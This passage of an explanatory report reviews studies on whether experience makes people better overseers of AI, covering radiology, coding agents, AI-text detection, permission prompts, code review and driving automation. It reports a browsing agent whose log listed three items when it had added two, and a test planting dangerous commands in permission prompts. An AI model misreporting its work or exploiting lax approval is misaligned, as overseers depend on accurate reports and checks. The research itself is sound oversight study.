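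The more experienced optometrists were significantly more confident in their diagnoses but not significantly more accurate. They also said they trusted the AI less, but their rate of agreement with it was not significantly lower. With 15 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest difference in accuracy.

Overall, the optometrists agreed with the hospital's diagnosis in 81% of cases without AI, 75% with the AI's suggestions and 68% with both the suggestions and the overlay. When the AI's leading diagnosis was wrong and there was no overlay, they gave the same wrong diagnosis in 58 of 90 answers.

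The overlay made them more willing to disagree with the AI, but mostly when it was right. They rejected 36% of its wrong diagnoses and 5% of its correct ones without the overlay, compared with 41% and 17% with it. By these figures, their ability to tell the AI's wrong diagnoses from its correct ones (d') fell from about 1.3 to 0.7. Yet they said they trusted the AI more with the overlay.

Some of these mistakes are debatable. In one case, the AI and the hospital both classified an eye as normal. But the overlay marked traces of a thin membrane on the retina, and seven optometrists diagnosed the membrane. Carmichael and colleagues note that both answers could be acceptable, depending on how much membrane counts as disease.

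AI can also make people more confident without making them look again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reassessed mammograms after seeing AI output. They sometimes changed a rating because the AI had pointed to something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment.

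### Radiologists and fabricated X-rays

Overseers may also have to recognise images that an AI has fabricated. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) describes a test of 17 radiologists from six countries, with 0 to 40 years of experience. Half of the 264 X-rays in the study were real and half were AI-generated.

The radiologists first rated the technical quality of a set of images without knowing the study's purpose. When the researchers then asked the radiologists whether they had noticed anything unusual, only 41% mentioned AI-generated images. Once they knew that some images were fake, they told real from fake with 75% accuracy on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Individual radiologists spotted between 58% and 92% of the images made with ChatGPT.

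Years of experience were not correlated with accuracy. With 17 people, only a correlation stronger than about 0.48 would have been statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Specialists in bones and joints were significantly more accurate than other radiologists. They may have recognised the fakes' unnaturally smooth bones and tidy fractures because they routinely look at real ones.

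Spotting a fake X-ray is a different skill from spotting a wrong diagnosis. A fake can show a convincing fracture that any radiologist would diagnose correctly. Years of practice with real patients teach radiologists what disease looks like, but may give them no practice with fabricated images. The lack of a link with experience here is therefore only weak evidence about whether senior radiologists are better at catching an AI's diagnostic errors.

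### How AI can help overall while its mistakes do harm

AI advice can improve results even if people often follow it when it is wrong. Jesse Gommers and colleagues published the full results of a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for standard reading by two radiologists. False alarms did not increase. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

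Gommers also worked on an eye-tracking study in which AI improved radiologists' accuracy and helped them focus more on suspicious areas (RSNA, *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*). Taib and colleagues found the reverse when the tool had missed a cancer. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane compares Taib's results with another 2026 study, in which AI brought general radiologists closer to breast specialists in the share of cancers they found. He argues that both results are real and that hospitals should evaluate the radiologist and the AI together.

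An invented example shows how an AI tool can help overall but do harm when it is wrong. Suppose a radiologist working alone finds 750 of 1,000 cancers. An AI tool marks 900 of them and misses the other 100. With the tool, the radiologist finds 85% of the marked cancers but only 40% of the unmarked ones, for a total of 805.

| Invented figures | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 900 cancers the AI marks | 675 | 765 |
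| 100 cancers the AI misses | 75 | 40 |
| All 1,000 cancers | 750 | 805 |

With the tool, the radiologist finds 55 more cancers overall but misses 35 more of the cancers that the tool failed to mark. A more experienced radiologist who found 55 of the unmarked cancers instead of 40 would raise the total only from 805 to 820. The AI would still have marked most of the cancers found, so a hospital that looked only at the total could easily overlook the difference between the two radiologists.

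## Experiments: does practice with AI make people better at checking it

Many programmers already hand work to AI agents, so researchers can directly compare task skill with AI familiarity in this group. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested which of the two helps people find an agent's mistakes.

### Programmers checking a coding agent

The 36 participants, aged 19 to 35, each used a coding agent to complete six short Python programming tasks. The researchers controlled the agent's first attempt. In two tasks its code was correct, in two it visibly failed the automatic checks, and in two it passed the checks but contained a hidden defect. The researchers warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

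In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had results (39%). Those who rated their Python skill more highly fixed more.

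| Self-rated Python skill | People | Hidden defects fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 16.7% |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39.1% |
| Advanced | 7 | 57.1% |

People who frequently gave AI agents multi-step work did not differ detectably from the others in how thorough they were or how many defects they fixed.

These groups are very small and each person faced only two hidden defects, so the advanced programmers fixed about eight of 14 defects and the beginners about two of 12. The correlation between skill and fixes was 0.34, but with 36 people the true figure could be anywhere from almost zero to about 0.6. The study could also have missed a modest benefit of experience with agents. Still, its failure to find one agrees with Yu and colleagues' reanalysis of chest X-ray readings, in which previous use of AI tools did not predict which radiologists gained from AI.

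Few of the participants' failures came from skipping checks altogether. In 65 of the 71 tasks they did something beyond the compulsory check, but in 23 tasks the extra check was too general, such as asking the agent to "check" its own code. In 35 tasks the participant produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they did not realise what it meant.

Programming skill may have helped more than practice with agents because a reviewer has to work out what could be wrong, design a test for it and understand the result. Someone can give an agent instructions for months without learning to do that. One participant noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the code treated capital and small letters alike, ran that test, and found the defect.

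### More defects fixed after feedback

Participants did three tasks, saw how their solutions had performed, and then did three more. Their results improved considerably, but their confidence hardly changed.

| Tasks with a hidden defect | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Made an extra check | 91.7% | 91.4% |
| Tested a risk specific to the task | 50.0% | 62.9% |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 41.7% | 57.1% |
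| Recognised the defect | 30.6% | 54.3% |
| Fixed the defect | 27.8% | 51.4% |
| Average confidence, 1 to 5 | 4.17 | 4.09 |

People checked about as often in the second round, but their checks were more likely to succeed. Because everyone received feedback, the improvement could have come from the feedback, from practice with the tasks and the software, or from both.

Some participants may have become more suspicious rather than more skilled. One said that failing a task in the first round "made me think there might be a trap". To distinguish the two, the researchers would also need to measure how often people wrongly rejected correct code.

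Suspicion may not last long either. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. It fits what a regular AI user told them in an earlier interview: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." An experiment with six tasks cannot show how checking changes over months, but logs from experienced users of coding agents can.

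### Confidence and thoroughness

Participants gave confidence ratings for 43 of the tasks in which they failed to fix the hidden defect. In 34 of these (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The less experienced programmers were no less confident than the others, even though they missed more defects.

Confidence was also a poor guide to which tasks were hard. Nine of 12 people fixed the billing defect, and their group's average confidence was 4.50. Only one of 12 fixed a defect that wrongly merged back-to-back classes in a timetable, yet that group's average confidence was 4.08.

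People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful. The ratings averaged 4.14 when participants fixed the defect and 3.49 when they did not. The sixteen people who fixed one defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, almost a point more thorough on the one they fixed. Some people always rate themselves as thorough, so a supervisor would learn more by comparing each reviewer's rating with that person's usual one.

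However, the participants gave these ratings after finishing, and someone who has just found a defect has good reason to feel thorough. Participants also spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on the tasks where they missed it, but they probably spent some of the extra time fixing the code.

### A clearer display that made people surer

An agent can also make checking harder by reporting its work badly. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three small studies. In the first, the researchers observed 12 employees of a large technology firm using a web-browsing agent. All were familiar with AI agents, though not with this one.

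Even so, 16 of 31 completed attempts at the set tasks ended in a wrong result. In one, the agent added only two items to a food order, but its log listed three, and the participant believed the log. People complained that the logs were too long and repetitive to check properly.

The researchers then designed a display that set out what the task required and what the agent had assumed. In a test, 12 people found errors faster with it than with the old display, by about 0.65 standard deviations. Their accuracy rose by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right, by 0.85 standard deviations.

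People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had approached the task reasonably. A sensible plan can still fail if the agent carries out one step badly. Familiarity with agents did not prevent these mistakes. It may have prevented others, but the researchers could not test this because they had no comparison group of unfamiliar users.

### Readers who can recognise AI writing

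Practice with AI seems much more useful for telling whether an AI wrote something. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, gave people 60 non-fiction articles, half by human writers and half by GPT-4o. Five people who often used language models for writing did extremely well, while four who used them little or not at all for writing were barely better than chance.

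| | Five frequent users | Four others |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written articles caught | 92.7% | 56.7% |
| Human articles wrongly flagged | 3.3% | About 52% |
| d', from the group averages | 3.3 | 0.1 |
| Average confidence, 1 to 5 | 4.39 | 4.03 |

The people who were almost guessing were nearly as confident as those who were almost always right.

The researchers chose the five frequent users partly for their accuracy. They began with five readers, one of whom edited AI-generated text every day and got almost everything right. They then recruited ten more people who had edited such text and gave them five articles that most of the first group had misjudged. Five of the ten got at least four right and went on to judge the full set, and four of them scored at least 90%.

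Only five of the 11 frequent users qualified, each by scoring at least 90%. Their average is a good estimate of what the best readers can achieve, but a newsroom could not expect the same from every editor who uses ChatGPT. Some of the five may have had a talent for the task before they ever used a language model.

Their skill was real, since someone guessing would almost never get 54 of 60 right. It also seems to depend on what people use AI for. One of the four weaker readers used AI every day, but worked in finance and operations. The other three worked with text but had hardly used AI. Perhaps a reader needs experience with both AI and text, although four people are too few to be sure.

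### When the next model writes differently

The five experts then judged 240 more articles, half of them from newer or disguised sources, without learning which of their earlier answers were wrong. Their majority verdict was wrong on only one of the study's 300 articles.

Individual experts were less reliable. One caught 93% of the GPT-4o articles that the researchers had paraphrased to hide their origin, but only 17% of those by o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model. When the researchers told o1-pro how to avoid sounding like an AI, this expert caught none. The expert had treated contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used both.

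An employer who tested this person on GPT-4o would have hired an excellent detector who became useless with the next model. The majority verdict stayed accurate because the experts looked for different things. For example, one noticed the names of invented people, while another checked whether quotations sounded natural.

Language models have habits that a regular user can learn. About two thirds of the GPT-4o articles included someone called Emily or Sarah, and the models overused words such as "testament" and "crucial". People who ask a chatbot for a draft also know that an AI wrote it, so each draft is a correctly labelled example. These are close to the conditions in which Kahneman and Klein expect intuition to become reliable.

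Users get no such label for factual mistakes, and the style of a sentence does not reveal them. Russell and colleagues did not study factual accuracy, and an editor who reliably recognises a chatbot's prose might still miss a wrong date in it.

All the AI-written articles came from 2024 models. Newer models may have different habits, and frequent users would have to learn those too.

### Estimating a score achieved with AI

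Overseers also need to know how good their results are. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, asked people to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test and then estimate how many they got right. The 246 people in the first study had to consult ChatGPT at least once for every problem. In the second study, 245 people used ChatGPT and 207 worked without AI.

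| | Actual score, of 20 | Estimated score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT, first study | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| With ChatGPT, second study | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Without AI, second study | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

People scored higher with ChatGPT than without it, but their average was slightly below the 13.65 that ChatGPT scored alone, so their checking added nothing overall. Many said they had copied the questions into ChatGPT and accepted its answers without further thought.

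People overestimated their scores whether or not they used ChatGPT. In the first study, ChatGPT users seemed more overconfident than an earlier sample of people who worked without AI. That difference was no longer clear in the second study, which had its own comparison group and promised everyone a small bonus for accurately estimating their score.

The participants were also poor at telling which of their answers were wrong. In the first study, their confidence averaged 82 out of 100 for correct answers and 77 for incorrect ones. When comparing one right and one wrong answer by the same person, that person would have been more confident in the right one only about 62% of the time. The figure was almost the same for people without AI.

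ChatGPT users also completed a questionnaire about their AI literacy. In both studies, those who claimed more technical understanding overestimated their scores by more, though they did not score any higher. The correlation between claimed understanding and overestimation was only about 0.2. If both measures follow a normal curve, the half of participants who claimed more understanding would overestimate by about one more problem than the other half.

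Participants rated their own AI literacy, so this may partly reflect a habit of rating themselves generously. The questionnaire also asked about practical use of AI, which had no significant link with overestimation in either study. The result suggests caution about people who believe they understand AI well, but it gives little reason to think that using AI often makes self-assessment worse.

In Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggests that AI literacy may be too technical to help people work well with AI. For instance, someone may know how a language model predicts the next word but not how to check its reasoning on a logic problem.

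### When a little knowledge goes with more reliance

Armed forces have seen people trust machines both too much and too little. In 2003, the automated systems of Patriot missile batteries made identification errors that contributed to two accidents, which killed three people. In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its assessment.

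Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how knowledge of AI affects people's use of its advice. They asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether aircraft were friendly or hostile from features such as wing and tail shape. Participants practised five times with feedback, then made ten more judgments under time pressure. After answering, they usually received a recommendation that they believed came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

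Sanchez and Dunning had found that beginners often become overconfident after a few lessons, so Horowitz and Kahn expected people with a little knowledge of AI to rely on it most. The table shows how often their statistical model predicts that people would change their answer after advice from the AI.

| Background in AI | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing or reading about AI | 19% | 29% | 22% |
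| Knowledge, from two quiz questions | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Using AI applications or programming | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The combined measure peaked at about the average level of AI background. Very few people were near the top of the scale, and only 25 of about 9,000 got both quiz questions right, so the figures for the highest level are much less certain than those for the middle.

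Changing an answer could also be reasonable for someone who couldn't tell the aircraft apart. The AI's advice was sometimes right, and participants had averaged only 53% in practice, when guessing would give 50%.

People who knew more about AI may, however, have been better at choosing when to take its advice. Horowitz and Kahn looked at participants who had done badly in practice and then changed an answer on the AI's advice. About half of the changes made by those with the least background in AI were from a wrong answer to a right one, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most.

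Participants who were better at the task were also less likely to change their answers after AI advice. Those who got every practice question right changed their answer about 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

### Why West Point cadets resisted wrong advice

Kahn and colleagues later gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier public sample who were 25 or under and had attended university.

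On the easier aircraft, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. These figures include trials in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the rates estimated by the statistical model were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training may explain the gap, because cadets study military decision-making and learn about AI. The cadets knew more about AI than the public, had used it more, and were less likely to believe that it is more accurate than people.

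But the cadets were also much better at recognising the aircraft. They got 77% of the practice questions right, compared with 52% for the public, so they more often had a reason to reject wrong advice. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but five practice questions are too few to measure skill precisely, so the adjustment may not have fully accounted for it.

The comparison may understate the cadets' advantage in one respect. There were only two possible answers, so wrong advice could mislead only people who had first answered correctly. The cadets probably did so more often, which gave them more chances to be misled.

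AI knowledge is a weaker explanation than it first appears. In the same statistical model, people's background in AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice. The cadets also changed their answers about half as often as the public did when the advice came from a human analyst, so they may have been reluctant to change their minds whoever was advising them.

That reluctance helped them in an experiment where the researchers decided at random whether the advice was right, but it could do harm with an AI that was nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues report that the cadets rejected correct advice as often as the public did, in about 45% of trials. But the number of trials suggests that this figure includes people who already agreed with the AI and kept their answer, so it is weak evidence about how willing either group was to accept a correction.

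The cadets did pay more attention than the public to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Making this distinction is better evidence of good judgment than a low rate of switching, because a stubborn person would have ignored both kinds of adviser.

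The two surveys also took place three years apart, the public one in 2022 and the cadets' in May 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap matters little because recognising aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology. But ChatGPT became widely known in between, and by 2025 many young people had seen a chatbot make a confident mistake. The cadets also all attended one selective American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries.

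Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training made the difference. West Point could test this by giving new cadets the aircraft task when they arrive and again after their AI training. It would also need a similar group that does the task twice without the training, since people may improve simply by repeating it.

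## Records of AI in use: what overseers do as months pass

An experiment with AI advice usually lasts an hour or two, so it cannot show how an overseer works after six months. Usage logs of AI agents and public records of code review can show this, and they cover many more people, but they rarely show which of the AI's outputs were wrong.

### Users who approve more and interrupt more

The AI company Anthropic makes a coding agent called Claude Code. When Anthropic studied the agent's users in late 2025 and early 2026, the agent by default asked for permission before each action, such as running a command. Users could turn on full auto-approval, which let the agent work without asking, and they could interrupt it at any time.

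Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users with different amounts of practice. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions became more common too. People with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. (A turn is the work the agent does between one user message and its next stop.)

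Anthropic thinks users oversee agents differently as they gain experience. New users check each action in advance, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong, perhaps with a better sense of when to do so. Among all users, the most common reason for interrupting was to give the agent missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), which is hard to do without paying some attention to the work.

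The same figures could also reflect growing complacency. Someone who turns off permission requests can no longer refuse an action before it happens and can stop one only by interrupting. Suppose the agent asks for permission four times per turn, and a new user refuses 3% of requests, the average Anthropic later reported. The new user then refuses at least one request in about 11% of turns and also interrupts in 5%. An experienced user with auto-approval refuses nothing and interrupts in 9%, so they step in less often overall even though they interrupt more.

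Anthropic acknowledges two other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and the default settings at the time pushed new users towards approving each action. People who dislike the agent may also stop using it long before their 750th session, so the most experienced group may be mainly people who liked it from the start.

Outside data show no such rise, although they do not separate new users from experienced ones. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of coding sessions that developers agreed to make public, users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, and the rate changed little over time. Users far more often let the agent finish and then objected, which they did after about 46% of prompts. Counting interruptions therefore misses most of users' corrections.

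### Why logs cannot show whether users are complacent

The table shows three invented users whose agent makes a serious error in 40 of every 1,000 turns.

| Invented figures, per 1,000 turns | New user | Experienced, attentive user | Experienced, complacent user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interruptions | 50 | 90 | 90 |
| Serious errors interrupted, of 40 | 20 | 32 | 12 |
| Interruptions for other reasons | 30 | 58 | 78 |
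| Catch rate | 50% | 80% | 30% |

A log that only counts interruptions shows 90 for both experienced users, although one catches 32 of the 40 errors and the other catches 12. Asking users why they interrupted would help a little, but it wouldn't reveal the errors they let through. To calculate a catch rate, someone has to find all 40 errors independently.

Some records include a measure of results. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while staff interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This is consistent with staff sensibly supervising the agent less because it had improved. But Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and a task with an error that staff missed could easily have looked like a success.

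In *SWE-chat*, users kept 65% of the agent's code when it wrote nearly all of the code, compared with 56% when they wrote more themselves. They may have kept more because the agent's work was better or because they checked it less. A security scan supports the second explanation, as it found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in the sessions left to the agent and 0.15 in the shared ones. However, the projects people leave to an agent may differ from those they share with it, and *SWE-chat* does not show whether people leave more to the agent as they gain experience.

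Knowledge of the task also seems to matter for results. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions, in which Claude rated how well each user seemed to understand the task. Novices succeeded, with firm evidence such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for people at the intermediate level or above. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code in 19% of cases, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

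These ratings are closer to task skill than to AI familiarity. They are consistent with the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which Python skill predicted who fixed an agent's hidden defects and practice with agents did not. But Claude rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts. One sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude rather than the reverse, so a session that went well may have made its user look more expert.

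### Permission prompts and a planted command

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that an automated check would replace most permission prompts by default. It defended the change in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that users approved 97% of the prompts. Anthropic suggests that many people were approving them by reflex.

The approval rate alone is weak evidence of this. If one command in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect overseer would approve the other 99%. Users did reject 39% of the plans that Claude presented, but that rate is hard to compare with the approval rate for commands, because people may reject a harmless plan to ask for a different approach. Still, users may well pay more attention to a few substantial decisions than to many small ones.

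Programmers' own accounts support the idea that approval can become a reflex. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), programmers said they had become less careful as they got used to an agent. They approved familiar prompts without much thought, and under deadline pressure they sometimes did not check at all. Their repeated approvals may therefore have come from habit or tiredness rather than greater trust in the agent.

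Anthropic also ran a seeded-error test, which gives more direct evidence about catch rates. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the test replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

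This fall happened within a single session, so it shows the effect of repetition over hours, and a night's rest might reverse it. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between people who saw it early and different people who saw it late. Anthropic does not report whether it chose the timing at random. Testers who had already clicked through 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start.

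The testers were not working on their own code either, so they had little to lose from a destructive command. A programmer whose own database was at risk might read the prompt more carefully. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual.

Anthropic did not report how often testers refused harmless commands, so it is unclear whether they became worse at recognising danger or only less willing to refuse. Suppose they refused 3% of harmless commands early on. Their d', which measures how well they told dangerous commands from harmless ones, would then be about 0.9. If they still refused 3% after 50 prompts, their d' would have fallen to 0.2. If they refused only 0.5% by then, their d' would still be 0.9, and they would only have become less willing to refuse.

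Anthropic had a commercial reason to show that people are poor at this task, since it was about to stop asking them to do it. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison accepts that constant approval requests do not lead to safe behaviour, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about how well the automated check resists attacks. An outside group could repeat the human part of the test with programmers working on their own projects, and spread the seeded commands over several months.

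### Code reviewers who approve more and comment less

Public code repositories show how individual overseers behave over longer periods. Programmers and AI agents propose changes to the code as "pull requests", and a person usually reviews each one before the change goes in. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents during seven months of 2025.

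Yu and colleagues split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half, and found that the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving and 28% less so. Between the first and last tenths of their experience, reviewers' requests for changes fell from 11.2% of reviews to 5.6%, and their comments fell from 1.01 per review to 0.79.

In the same repositories, approvals of agents' pull requests rose between January and June while approvals of human programmers' pull requests fell from 37.8% to 29.1%, so a general rise in leniency doesn't explain the change. A reviewer's experience also predicted approval better than the calendar date did, which suggests that better agents don't explain the whole change either.

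Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, because the people who approved more also commented less. They argue that reviewers with good reason to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely. But a comment usually records a problem, so even a careful reviewer would comment less on better code. The agents received updates during the study, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality, so they could not rule out better code as the explanation.

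Reviewers also have more work than they used to. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers over 28 months at a software company whose chief technology officer had told engineers to double their output with AI.

| At the company | Before widespread AI use | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
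| Pull requests that an AI reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |

The number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The typical reviewer kept commenting in about three reviews a month, while their approvals without comment doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of time for careful review and to have approved the rest with little scrutiny.

A similar pattern appears in open-source AI projects. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found that by mid-2026 human comments per line of AI-assisted code had fallen to 36% of the early 2024 rate, while the typical regular contributor was submitting 2.8 times as much code. If all code had grown at that rate and reviewers had written the same number of comments, comments per line would have fallen to about 35%. Comments per line also fell for code with no detected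 AI use, to 46% of the earlier rate. Much of the decline may therefore have come from the growth in code, regardless of what reviewers had learned about AI.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality when review became less thorough. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and AI-written changes were not followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. Perhaps much of the earlier reviewing had caught little. But developers reverse a change only when somebody notices a problem, so these measures would miss an undiscovered security hole. A company could check by having a second person closely review a random sample of the changes that passed without comment.

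### Drivers who get used to the car

Some cars can steer within a lane and control their own speed, but the driver still has to watch the road and take over when the system fails. For *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), Reagan, Teoh and colleagues lent ten volunteers a Volvo with one such system, Pilot Assist, and recorded every trip. They followed the same drivers throughout, so a difference between novices and veterans cannot explain the results.

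After a month with Pilot Assist, drivers were more than three times as likely as at the beginning to show signs of disengagement, such as handling a phone, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) first reported smaller increases, but the institute, which is funded by American car insurers, corrected them after finding errors in how researchers had coded the video.

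The volunteers could also use adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and distance but leaves the steering to the driver. Even late in the study, they were no more disengaged when using it than when driving without automation. Steering may keep drivers attentive because they cannot stop doing it for long. If so, a person overseeing an AI may stay more alert if they still do part of the work than if they only watch.

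Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) later studied 29 more drivers in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*. Two of the three groups became more distracted or more likely to drive hands-free in the second half of the month. The third group was often distracted and often drove hands-free from the start. The researchers suggest that this group may have learned to rely on the system within days because they had driven mostly on roads where it works well.

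Neither study measured how well drivers handled a failure. Whether a driver is holding the wheel doesn't reliably show whether they are paying attention. But a driver typing on a phone will probably notice a drifting car later than one who is not.

### Endoscopists when the AI is switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for growths called adenomas, some of which turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors performed without such a tool once they had become used to it.

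The Hospitalist reports that four Polish centres introduced the AI at the end of 2021 and then chose at random which colonoscopies to do with it. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with unaided ones from the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, they found one in only 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI, according to HMP Global Learning Network. The rate fell by 6 percentage points, or about a fifth, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5 points. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

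The doctors had kept doing some colonoscopies without AI, so three months seems a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma. They may have become less attentive instead. Scientific American quotes the researchers' suggestion that constant exposure to AI can make clinicians "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they decide without it. Bainbridge's argument about lost practice would predict a slower decline, over years in which doctors rarely worked without AI.

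Something other than AI may also have changed between the two periods. The random choice prevented doctors from saving difficult patients for the AI, but it could not ensure that patients in the later months were like those in the earlier ones. The centres also did more colonoscopies after the AI arrived, 1,382, up from 795, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, has said that more studies are needed to confirm the effect. A stronger study would introduce the AI at only some centres and track unaided detection at all of them.

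If the effect is real, it matters for overseeing the AI as well as for working without it when the software breaks down. An endoscopist whose unaided search has weakened would be more likely to miss adenomas that the AI does not mark, much as the breast-screening readers whom Taib and colleagues tested missed unmarked cancers.

### Patent examiners over a career

AI agents have not been in use long enough to show how ten years of overseeing them affects a person. Patent examiners are a useful comparison because they spend whole careers approving or rejecting other people's work and rarely learn which of their approvals were mistakes.

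In *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes* (2012), Mark Lemley and Bhaven Sampat found that longer-serving examiners at the US patent office cited less prior art (earlier inventions that might show an idea is not new). These examiners also granted more patents, and more often without first rejecting the application. The pattern resembles that of the code reviewers who approved more and commented less.

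Researchers disagree about whether these examiners had become less rigorous. An examiner who knows a field well may need only one earlier invention to settle a question for which a beginner needs ten. Experienced examiners may also be better at helping applicants narrow a claim until it deserves a patent. Lemley and Sampat compared different examiners, so the difference could also arise because stricter examiners were more likely to leave.

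The time allowed for each application also shrinks as examiners are promoted. In a 2017 study, Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman followed individual examiners through these promotions and found that they searched less and granted more as their time was cut. This supports the charge that examiners become less rigorous, but much of the blame lies with the workload. An organisation that promotes its best AI overseers and gives them twice as many outputs to check could get the same result, however much they have learned on the job.

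## Trials of selection, training and feedback

An organisation whose overseers don't improve by themselves could hire people who are already good at the work, train the staff it has, tell them when they are wrong, or combine several people's verdicts. Researchers have tested all four methods, mostly on people who compare faces or try to spot AI-generated ones.

### Choosing people by test

Some police forces choose officers for their talent for recognising faces. *Face Recognition by Metropolitan Police Super-Recognisers* describes four such officers in London, who averaged 95.8% on the Glasgow Face Matching Test, compared with 81.3% for 194 police trainees. *Selecting police super-recognisers* reports that officers who did very well on three standard tests were about as accurate as forensic examiners when researchers retested them in the laboratory.

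These officers may also have been more motivated than the people they were compared with. In *Improving face identification with specialist teams*, Balsdon, Summersby and colleagues (2018) measured the effect of selection itself. They gave 114 students several tests, then brought them back a week later to do a version of the passport officers' task, comparing each applicant with four similar faces chosen by face recognition software. Those who had scored at least one standard deviation above average in the first week got 77.9% right in the second, compared with 70.5% for the whole group. Many of the selected students still scored below average.

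Selection reduced false alarms more than misses. The selected students wrongly reported a match for 13.1% of applicants who had none, compared with 20.8% for the whole group, and caught 78.1% of the real matches, compared with 74.5%. A passport office that selected staff this way would wrongly flag fewer applicants but miss nearly as many frauds.

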